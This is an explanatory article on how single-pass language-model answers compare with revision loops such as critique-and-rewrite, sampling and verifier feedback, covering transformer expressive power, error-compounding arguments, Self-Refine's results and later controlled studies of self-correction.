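# Single-pass answers and revision loops in language models

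## What is the difference between a single-pass answer and a loop?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. A *single-pass answer* is the model's reply to one request, given to the user as first written, with no review by anyone. A *loop* is a procedure that feeds the model's earlier output, or the result of acting on that output, into a further request. For example, a program can ask the model to review its earlier reply, try again, or work from the result of running the code it has just written. Since 2022, researchers have run many experiments to find out how much loops improve on single-pass answers and when they make the answers worse.

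### How a model writes

The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It receives a text, the *context*, and computes from it a probability for every token that could come next. The part of the context that holds the user's instructions is the *prompt*. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, describe the rest of the procedure: draw one token from that distribution, append it to the input, and repeat. A text of three tokens therefore has the probability

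p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

and a text of five hundred tokens has five hundred such factors. Each factor depends on everything to its left and on nothing to its right. The reply ends when the model produces a token that marks the end, or when it reaches a length limit.

Because sampling is random, the same prompt can give a different text each time, so it can make sense to send it more than once. The model also cannot erase what it has written. It can correct a clumsy opening later in the text, but the opening stays in the context and influences every later token. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in *DeputyDev* (2025), compared this to asking someone to type an essay straight through with "no backspacing allowed".

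Other designs exist, although *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes left-to-right generation as the dominant approach. A diffusion model starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over several passes. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) points out that a later pass can change an early word, but the model has to reprocess the whole sequence at every step. *Reviser* (2026) describes an experimental model that writes by moving a cursor and has a Delete action, which helps only if the model detects the error. In tests, the model deleted a planted word about 85% of the time when it merely repeated the word to its left, but only about 5% of the time when it was a plausible stray word from GPT-2 small, an old language model. That was hardly more than the 2 to 4% rate with nothing planted.

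The model's parameters also stay fixed during use, so it keeps no memory of its own from one request to the next. *Conversation state*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a programmer who wants a reply to the third line of a knock-knock joke has to send the first two lines again with it. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its servers, so that the programmer sends only a reference to it, but the old text still counts as input and OpenAI bills for it again. Some products keep notes about a user between sessions in the same way, with a program that saves the notes outside the model and puts them back into the context later. So a model that revises its own draft has access to that draft only because the next prompt contains it.

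### Calls, chains of thought and scaffolds

A *call* is one run of this procedure, from prompt to finished reply. Within a call, the model may write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its final answer. These steps are useful because they become part of the context, so the final answer depends on them as it does on the prompt. A chain of thought does not make a loop, since there is still only one call.

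A loop needs a program outside the model to carry the draft from one call to the next. This program, called the *scaffold*, also writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, keeps its memory and ends the run. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, says the term is fuzzy, but that one definition is any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. The term generally excludes changes to the model itself, such as further training. A scaffold is *static* if its prompts and order of steps stay as the programmer wrote them during use.

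Many sources from 2026 say *harness* instead. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as what turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into an agent that has state and pursues goals. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) treats a single call as the limiting case of an agent, one that may use the model only once, "for a one-shot answer", and takes no outside action. "One-shot" is a common name for single-pass answers, but it is ambiguous because it also describes a prompt that contains one worked example.

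### Two meanings of "reflexive"

Taking a model's immediate response as final is also called *reflexive* use, a term that draws on the reflex agent of AI textbooks. A simple reflex agent acts only on its current input, by rules of the form "if this condition, then that action". For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature is below the set level, and it keeps no record of earlier temperatures. Similarly, a single model call takes one input and produces one response, and nothing checks the response before it goes out. The comparison is limited because a language model performs a very large computation for each token and can respond to a long history if the prompt includes it.

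"Reflexive" can also mean nearly the opposite of what it means for a thermostat. A reflexive pronoun refers back to its own subject, and some writers call an agent reflexive because it turns back on its own work. Appropri8 (2025), a company blog, uses "reflexive agents" for agents that evaluate their own reasoning after each step. The title of *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar sense, since its method trains agents to notice failed tool calls and user corrections, and to recover. So does the name of Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model writes down what went wrong and reads those notes on its next attempt.

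### One task, five arrangements

Suppose a shop wants a description of a water bottle in exactly 50 words, and the text must contain "steel", "leakproof" and "dishwasher".

With one call, the scaffold sends the instruction and passes on the reply. The model has no separate word counter. By the fortieth word it is partway through a sentence, and if that sentence needs another seventeen words, the text runs over the limit. The shop then receives all 57 words, even if "dishwasher" is missing.

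The prompt could also tell the model to plan first. Before the description, the model then writes that it will use three sentences of 17, 17 and 16 words, and assigns each required term to one of them. It may even write a trial version with a number after every word. That puts the running count into the context, where the next token can depend on it, so the final text has a better chance of being exactly 50 words long. But the model may miscount, and nobody has checked the count, so this is still a single-pass answer.

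Critique and rewrite takes three calls. The first produces the 57-word draft. The second receives the task and the draft, with an instruction to list the draft's faults. The third receives the task, the draft and the critique, and produces a new version. Ng recommended this pattern under the name Reflection in a letter in the newsletter The Batch (27 March 2024), where he reported "surprising performance gains" from his own experience. When the model judges its own output with no outside information, the procedure is called *self-critique*, or often "intrinsic self-correction" in papers. The result then depends on the critique. If the critique miscounts the draft as 50 words and lists all three terms as present, the rewrite has nothing to repair. If the draft was fine but the critique lists it as too short, the rewrite may ruin it. Two quantities therefore matter in any test of revision.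 The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *spoil rate* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

The scaffold can instead send the original prompt ten times and choose among the results. The ten descriptions will differ, and no call has access to the others' output. If each has a one in five chance of meeting the conditions, and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one meets them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The scaffold still needs a way to pick it out. A majority vote can work for arithmetic, where several samples may agree on a number, but not here, because hardly any two descriptions will match word for word. A further call can read all ten and choose, with the same risk of miscounting as before, or a program can count.

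The last arrangement puts that program inside the loop. A few lines of code split the draft at the spaces, count the pieces and search for the three terms. The scaffold then calls the model again with the task, the draft and the result ("57 words; 'dishwasher' missing"). The second version has 49 words and all three terms. The third has 50, and the scaffold stops. The word count is *outside feedback*, which is information the model did not generate. The counting program is also a *verifier*, which is anything that decides whether a candidate answer is acceptable. A trained model can also be a verifier, as can the same model under another prompt. This verifier reliably checks only the word count and the presence of the three terms, so it would accept 50 words of nonsense that included them.

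### Three questions to ask of any loop

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early methods, divides correction among three components: a model that produces the output, a critic that gives feedback on it, and a refiner that repairs it. A single model can fill all three roles. The survey sorts methods along five dimensions, but three questions matter most for understanding the experiments.

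A loop can revise one draft or sample several. Revision keeps what was good in a draft, but the draft's mistakes also stay in the context and can influence the new version. Fresh samples avoid this but gain nothing from earlier attempts. The two methods are easy to combine, for instance by sampling ten drafts and revising the best. Sampling ten drafts and sorting them with a program is not strictly a loop, because no output goes back into a model. It still belongs in the comparison because it is another way to use extra calls on one task, and revision should beat it at equal compute if it is worth the trouble.

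Revision loops differ in where their feedback comes from. In their survey, Pan and colleagues distinguish between feedback from the model itself and external feedback, which comes from other trained models, tools, knowledge sources or evaluation metrics. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes two methods from 2023 that differ in this respect. Self-Refine has a model generate, criticise and revise, while CRITIC requires a check with a tool, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, before it accepts a revision. The survey counts criticism from a second trained model as external. That model may well catch things the writing model misses, but it need not have any more access to the facts. The form of the feedback also matters. A score of 0.6 gives the model very little information about what to change, whereas "57 words" implies the remedy.

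The programmer can fix the number of rounds in a loop, a verifier can end the loop when a draft passes, or the model can end it by marking the work finished. A loop that waits for a pass also needs a cap on the number of rounds, because otherwise a draft that never passes would keep it running, and costing money, indefinitely. Gunsilius and colleagues draw a related distinction between workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls, and agents in the current sense of the word, in which the model chooses which actions to take and in what order.

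| Arrangement | Model calls | Drafts | Source of feedback | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | One | None | The end of the reply |
| One call with a chain of thought | 1 | One, perhaps with trial versions before it | Only the model's own notes | The end of the reply |
| Critique and rewrite | 3 | One, which the model revises | The model | The programmer's fixed sequence |
| Ten samples with a choice | 10, or 11 if a model chooses | Ten | A model or a program, which only selects | The programmer's fixed number |
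| Word-counting loop | 3 in the example | One, which the model revises | The counting program | A pass, or the cap on rounds |

Reasoning models blur the distinction between the table's upper rows. Reinforcement learning has trained such a model to write a long chain of thought, in which it may draft the description, count 57 words, discard the draft and start again, all within one call. The text of this reasoning can look very much like critique and rewrite, but the definitions here are based on the number of calls, so the result counts as a single-pass answer. A single-pass answer may therefore include revision.

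### The test sets

Experiments seldom use product descriptions. They need tasks with a right answer that a script can mark, and the same few collections turn up again and again:

- GSM8K contains school mathematics problems in words, each with a number as its answer.
- CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.
- HotpotQA contains factual questions that require a reader to combine information from more than one Wikipedia article.
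- HumanEval contains 164 short programming tasks in Python, with tests that run each solution.
- ARC-AGI, in its original form, contains visual puzzles: the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

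## Why might a second pass find what the first one missed?

In critique and rewrite, a model writes a draft and then reviews it with the same parameters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why, if a model can correct its answer, it did not give the correct one in the first place.

### The argument against a second look

Huang and colleagues were sceptical that a second pass would help. They argued that if the model is well trained and the first prompt is carefully written, the first response should already be the best one available for that prompt, given the method of picking tokens. Asking for a critique only adds to the prompt. The model then produces a response that fits both the question and the request, and on a reasoning task the request may contain nothing that helps with the question.

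A second pass can also do harm. Asking a model to find problems with an answer makes it more likely to report some, whether or not the answer has any. Huang and colleagues give the example of CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often related to the question, so a model that reconsiders a right answer can easily switch to a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell in their experiments. They also noticed that a second prompt sometimes helps only because it describes the task better than the first, in which case the better description should have been in the first prompt.

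The argument becomes sharper in terms of probability. Call the question x, the right answer a, the draft y and the critique c. The model computes y from x and some random numbers, and then c from x, y and some more random numbers. Nothing new has come in from the world, so

p(a | x, y, c) = p(a | x)

and a reasoner with the model's knowledge and unlimited time would learn nothing about a from reading the draft and the critique. (A search result is different, because it can contain facts that neither x nor the model's parameters contained.) But a language model does not have unlimited time. It can gain from a second look wherever the first pass made poor use of what was already there, so the puzzle turns on how a first pass might fall short.

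The first pass may miss the right answer through bad luck, because models often pick tokens with some randomness. A model that puts 70% of its probability on the right answer will still give a wrong one in 30% of its drafts. Bad luck alone doesn't justify a critique step, since drawing more samples can also deal with it. But the model may also have had too little computation, committed itself too early, or faced a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

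### More tokens, more computation

Almost all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from the positions before it and processes the result. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected in his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) that such models have a constant number of computational steps between input and output.

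A person asked for the final order of five different cups in a row after a thousand swaps would take the swaps one at a time, since each swap acts on the order the previous one left. A model with eighty layers that has to answer at once cannot do that for a thousand swaps. It can combine some of them in parallel, but most computer scientists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for swap lists of every length.

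*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the proof that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length n of the input. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and all but "not" can take any number of inputs. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is constant, so is the depth of the combined circuit. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with about log n bits.

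Written steps change this. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains when it may write t(n) tokens before its answer. They placed the set of problems it can then solve, CoT(t(n)), between known classes:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

A language model that writes t(n) tokens can do whatever a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, does in about t(n) steps. It can't do more than such a machine could with memory proportional to t(n) + log n. The table combines these results with a tighter bound for short chains from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

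| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | At least every problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are an example, and their 120 possible orders are the states. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes the current state as a token. At the next step, it retrieves that token and the next input symbol, looks up the new state and writes it down. After n + 1 steps it has the answer. The written tokens serve as memory, which the stack of layers lacks. To simulate a general computer, the transformer writes a record of each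 change to the computer's memory and works out the current contents from those records when needed.

These results have limits. No one has proved that TC⁰ and P are different classes, though few experts expect them to be the same. The constructions use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which positions gather information) and a slightly modified architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that they proved what a transformer could express with the right parameters, not that training will find those parameters. Three years later, Kolaitis and Sengupta still list the connection with trained models as a central challenge.

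Even at their strongest, the results support writing out steps rather than revising. They explain why a model that first answered immediately might do better by working through the problem in a second call, since the second call could compute something the first could not. But the transformer in the proof writes each state once, correctly, and never changes it. The same steps would have worked in the first call, and a chain of thought is still a single pass. A 300-token critique adds as much computation as 300 more tokens of working before the first answer. Any advantage specific to revision must therefore come from having a draft to look at.

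### Early mistakes

A draft might be worth a second look because the model wrote it from left to right and could not delete anything. In a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records, LeCun compared this way of writing to the automatic reply of someone who is concentrating on something else. His slides contain a more formal argument that long answers are bound to go wrong. Spelled out, it has four premises:

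1. Every token either keeps the text within the set of correct answers or takes it outside.
2. The probability e that a token takes the text outside is the same at every position.
3. Errors at different positions are independent.
4. A text that has gone outside never comes back.

An answer of n tokens is then correct only if all n tokens stay inside, which has the probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

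If the error rate e is 1% per token, the probability that a 100-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 500 tokens it is below 1%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens when e is 1% and 700 when e is 0.1%. A better model therefore only delays the decline. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he presented the argument again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

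The algebra is right, so any dispute has to be about the premises. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in the 2024 interview. The constant error rate is doubtful too, since the rate could rise or fall as the text gets longer. In training, a model predicts the next token of existing text, but in use it continues its own text, including its own mistakes. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the extra errors it causes and found that, in models of that time, they grew almost in proportion to the length of the text.

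Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about current models in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They estimate from other teams' measurements that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. Most of the risk of error lies in these key tokens, since the rest are almost determined by the context. If 9 tokens out of 100 are key, each with a 5% chance of error, and the others are always correct, the whole text is correct with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If all 100 tokens had a 5% chance of error, that probability would be about 0.6%. They also expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

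An early error is permanent in the sense that the wrong token stays in the text, but a model can still correct it in later tokens. For example, a model might write "17 × 6 = 112. No, 7 × 6 is 42, so it is 102." The text contains a false equation, but someone who marks only the final answer would count it as correct. The premise that errors are permanent matters most for revision, and some recent work still relies on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and the correct one in a way that never lets later tokens reduce it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) assumes that the model itself cannot roll back an early error.

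Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which errors are recoverable. The text is either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability e, or returns to it with probability r. If p is the probability of being on track now, then the probability at the next step is

p′ = (1 − e) · p + r · (1 − p)

In the long run p settles where the flow out, e · p, equals the flow back, r · (1 − p), which gives p = r/(r + e). If e is 0.01 as before and r is, for illustration, 0.2, a mistake lasts five steps on average and the text is on track 0.2/0.21 of the time, or about 95%. This holds after a hundred tokens or ten thousand. So p no longer falls exponentially as the text gets longer, even though the model is just as likely to go wrong at any given step.

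The result depends heavily on r. If r were 0.001, the text would be on track only 9% of the time. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to data on success and length but reports no results. The recovery he has in mind also relies on a strict checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, that lets a program go back and sample again. So the calculation shows that a collapse is not inevitable, but it gives no reason to think that models recover well without help. Text that is on track at the end may also still contain earlier errors. This doesn't matter for a sum with one final answer, but a faulty line in a computer program does damage unless something removes it. A second call has an advantage in that case because it can produce a clean version without the line.

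The same equation describes repeated revision, with the spoil rate in place of e and the repair rate in place of r. Suppose a model gets 90% of its first answers right, and each round of revision repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. After one round, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. If the rates stay the same, further rounds bring it down towards 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Revision lowers accuracy here even though the repair rate is four times the spoil rate, because the model starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. For a model that starts at 50%, the same rates would raise accuracy to 57.5% after one round.

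Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a step can fit everything before it and still be wrong, with the fault showing only in what follows. In a sudoku, for example, a 7 may break no rule when the solver writes it, but ten moves later some cell has no possible digit left. A reviewer can use those later moves, which the solver did not have when it wrote the 7. Wang and colleagues prove that a checker that tests each step only against what came before it cannot always tell where a chain of reasoning first shows a fault. This is consistent with the equation p(a | x, y, c) = p(a | x), because the later moves are consequences that the solver has worked out and add no facts about the puzzle.

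However, the contradiction does not show which move caused it. A reviewer who changes only the cell where it appeared leaves the 7 in place. A model can also reach the same contradiction in its chain of thought within a single call, so the benefit comes from looking back at earlier moves, whether or not that takes a second call.

### Checking and finding

Some problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Take the formula

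(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

The task is to make each of A, B and C true or false so that (A or B), (not A or C) and (not B or not C) are all true. Suppose the draft makes A, B and C all true. The first two conditions hold, but the third fails because it needs at least one of B and C to be false. Checking the draft finds this error and narrows the repair to changing B or C. Setting C to false would break (not A or C), but setting B to false satisfies all three conditions.

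Only two of the eight possible combinations satisfy this formula, and a person can find one by hand. But each new variable doubles the number of combinations. With 30 variables there are more than a billion, while checking one still means looking at each bracket only once. When each bracket contains three terms, no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The check also suits a transformer, because the model can examine all the brackets in parallel, without a long chain of dependent steps.

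The most direct explanation is that a model may be able to recognise a wrong answer even when it cannot produce a right one, just as most people can test a key in a lock but cannot cut one. This advantage exists only in principle. A model that miscounts the words in a draft can also misread a bracket when checking, and may then change an answer that was correct.

The advantage can disappear with a factual question. Suppose someone asks for the birth year of a minor poet and the draft gives 1847. To check this, the model needs to know the birth year, and if it knew that, the draft would probably have been right. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly distinguish slips in reasoning, which tend to differ from one sample to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which make every sample fail in the same way. A review could still detect that something was wrong if the draft also mentioned a book that the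 poet published in 1839, but this wouldn't supply the right year.

Checking, too, involves several abilities. In the 2022 paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well language models produce an answer, judge whether an answer is good, and write a critique of its flaws. Most of the work concerned summaries of texts. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries, but the results also suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not express in their critiques. A loop that passes on only a written critique may therefore lose some of what the model could have contributed as a judge. The models predated ChatGPT and were specially trained to write critiques. Finding the exact place where reasoning goes wrong has remained hard since then. Wang and colleagues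 cite two benchmarks from 2025, ProcessBench and DeltaBench, on which even strong checking models had difficulty.

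## Can a model improve an answer by criticising it without outside help?

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known evidence that a model can improve its answers this way. They ran the same loop of criticism and revision on seven tasks with the OpenAI models of the time and reported that it beat single-pass answers by about 20 percentage points on average. Much of the gain disappeared when other researchers tested such loops under stricter conditions. Self-critique still helps on some tasks, mainly those where the model can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

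### The Self-Refine loop

Self-Refine needs one model, no extra training and three prompts: one for drafting (p_gen), one for feedback (p_fb) and one for rewriting (p_refine). Write x for the task, M for the model and ‖ for joining texts together. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model writes a draft, y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x).
2. The model receives the task and the latest version, and writes feedback on it, fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ).
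3. The scaffold ends the run if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score, or if the loop has reached its cap of four rounds.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the answer, yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ), and the loop returns to step 2.

The feedback prompt contains only the latest version. The rewriting prompt contains every earlier version with its feedback. This history should help the model avoid repeating a mistake, but it makes the prompt longer with each rewrite. A run with three rewrites takes seven calls: one for the draft, three for feedback and three for the rewrites.

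Each prompt includes worked examples. Madaan and colleagues chose examples of feedback that named the faulty phrase or line and proposed a change. In one example, the draft is a Python function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the rewrite replaces the loop with that single line.

A later version isn't always better. When the model invented an acronym for a long title, four successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25, because a gain in one respect, such as spelling, came with a loss in another. For that task, the scaffold kept the highest-scoring version rather than the last. The model also did the scoring, so this was still self-critique.

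### Large gains in dialogue, almost none in mathematics

The results for GPT-4, the strongest model in the experiment, varied a great deal from task to task.

| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Readable code | % of variables with suitable names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
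| Text with 20 to 30 required words | % coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Faster code | % of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | % correct | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For each of the three models, the two conversation scores add up to 100, so they look like shares of head-to-head choices. If so, GPT-4 picked the revised reply about three times out of four, which does not mean that the revised replies were three times as good. GPT-4 was also judging replies that it had written and criticised itself. Madaan and colleagues compared 150 pairs per task themselves, without knowing which version was which. In conversation they preferred the revised reply in 48% of pairs and the first reply in 20%, and had no preference in the rest. That supports GPT-4's verdict, but it would be more convincing if the human judges had not invented the method.

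In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, yet about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if the other 6% were all wrong answers, ChatGPT had approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. Madaan and colleagues then used the correct answers to select which solutions the models should rewrite. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, from 74.8% to 76.2% for ChatGPT and from 92.9% to 93.8% for GPT-4. These gains were larger than those without the correct answers, but still modest. GPT-4 fixed only about one in eight of its wrong answers, even when it was given only wrong answers to rewrite.

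They also tested how much the content of the feedback matters. In one variant the model received generic feedback ("Improve the efficiency of the code"), and in another it rewrote its answer without feedback.

| Task and model | First answer | Rewriting without feedback | Generic feedback | Specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code, ChatGPT | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
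| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 11.4 | 0 | 31.2 | 43.2 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that specific, actionable feedback is important. The sentiment scores support this well. The program and acronym scores are weaker evidence, because specific feedback beat generic feedback by only 1.5 and 2.4 points. With 1,000 programs and 250 acronyms, differences that small could easily be chance. For acronyms, nearly half of the total gain came from rewriting with no feedback.

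Bad feedback also explains most of the failures. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases from code and mathematics in which the loop had not improved the answer. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%. Extra rounds brought diminishing gains on most tasks. On the task with required words, average coverage across the three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and then 49.7% over three extra rounds.

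The loop also needs a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often could not write feedback in the right format, and when given feedback it tended to repeat its old answer. When ChatGPT took over the feedback and rewriting, accuracy on Vicuna's mathematics answers rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT did much better, scoring 74.8%, when it solved the problems from scratch instead of revising Vicuna's poor drafts.

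### The break-even condition

The equation for repeated revision also shows when a round of revision raises accuracy. If p is the share of first answers that are right, r the repair rate and s the spoil rate, accuracy after one round is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p gives the change:

p′ − p = (1 − p)r − ps

This is positive only if (1 − p)r is larger than ps. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)s gives the break-even condition:

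r/s > p/(1 − p)

| Accuracy of first answers | The repair rate must exceed the spoil rate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a model is 90% accurate and revision makes 2% of its right answers wrong, it has to correct more than 18% of its wrong answers for revision to raise its accuracy. If revision makes 12% of its right answers wrong, it would have to correct more than 108% of its wrong ones, which is impossible.

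Self-criticism can lower a model's accuracy even when the critique is quite good at telling wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and its critique flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones. If rewriting fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils half of the flagged right ones, the model gains 40 right answers and loses 45.

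Revision doesn't necessarily hurt strong models. If the spoil rate is zero, revision can't lower accuracy, however high the initial accuracy. The loop in Self-Refine came close to a zero spoil rate in mathematics, because a critique that approves nearly every answer spoils very few correct ones, though it also repairs very few wrong ones.

### Three controls

Huang and colleagues argued that revising a well-prompted first answer does not improve it. They tested this by removing three advantages that earlier experiments had given to revision: access to the correct answers, a better description of the task in the second prompt than in the first, and more model calls.

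Some earlier loops checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the two matched. Such a loop never revises a right answer, so it can't turn one into a wrong answer, and any repair raises accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with this check and then without it, so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. All figures are percentages of right answers.

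| Model and test | First answer | With correct answers to stop the loop | Without them, round 1 | Without them, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

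With the correct answers available, every score rose. Without them, none did.

Random guessing could have produced most of the rise from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, given the same help. Each question has five options. A program that was told when an answer was wrong, and then picked at random among the options it had not yet tried, would find the right one within two more attempts half the time. That would correct half of the 24.2% of answers that were wrong and bring accuracy to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's critiques therefore added less than two points to what guessing could have achieved.

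Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 sampled GSM8K problems. It answered 191 correctly at first, 183 after one round of revision and 178 after two. The sample is small, and with only nine wrong answers at the start, there was little room to improve. At 95.5% accuracy, revision raises the score only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 21 times the share of right answers it spoils.

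The wording of the critique prompt contributed to the losses. The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told the model to review its answer and find problems with it, which presupposes that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo. When they asked the model only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. With the same prompt, Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 58.0%, and to 41.5% after a second round. Careful wording can therefore prevent most of the damage in a strong model, but none of the wordings they tried improved accuracy.

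For the second control, Huang and colleagues returned to the Self-Refine task with 20 to 30 required words. They noticed that the original drafting prompt did not clearly state that every word had to appear, and that only the feedback made this clear. Madaan and colleagues had reported that the loop raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a later version of the model, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the model to include all the words, and coverage reached 81.8% in a single call. Running the Self-Refine loop on those better drafts took seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1%.

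The third control held the number of responses equal, and a majority vote among independent answers did better than a debate among copies of the model.

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that revision may help with style or safety, because a model can often recognise an inappropriate reply even if it cannot find the error in a calculation. But the task with required words shows why the first prompt needs scrutiny in these cases too. If the instruction to check for an engaging tone appears only in the feedback prompt, the revised reply will probably be more engaging, but including that instruction in the first prompt might have produced the same result without revision.

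### A survey of the early evidence

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied similar standards to research published up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* In their view, a fair test starts from the best first answer the model can give using the same information it has during revision. They found no major study in which a model improved such answers on general tasks through prompting alone.

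Some of the studies with positive results had used correct answers inside the loop, and others had started from weak first prompts. Kamoi and colleagues found that some worked examples in Self-Refine's drafting prompts did not match the task, for instance because they had the wrong target label, while the revision prompts were correct. In research on harmful replies, the first prompt often did not tell the model to avoid harm. Such experiments can show that a model can detoxify a reply, but not that revising is better than asking for a harmless reply in the first place.

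They also concluded that feedback is the bottleneck. Models can usually improve an answer when given reliable criticism, but they have trouble producing that criticism themselves. This fits the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined by hand.

Kamoi and colleagues allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check its list by answering a separate question about each person's birthplace. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and checking a solution only requires working out the result. Kamoi and colleagues also include writing text that must contain certain words. Huang and colleagues' result complicates this last example, because revision lowered coverage of the required words once the first prompt was clear.

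Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion covers only the evidence up to that date and does not rule out that self-critique could work. Most of the studies had used simple feedback prompts, and they saw room for better ones. In their checklist for future research, they also require negative studies to use strong revision prompts, because a poor prompt for the critique makes the results as uninformative as a poor prompt for the first draft.

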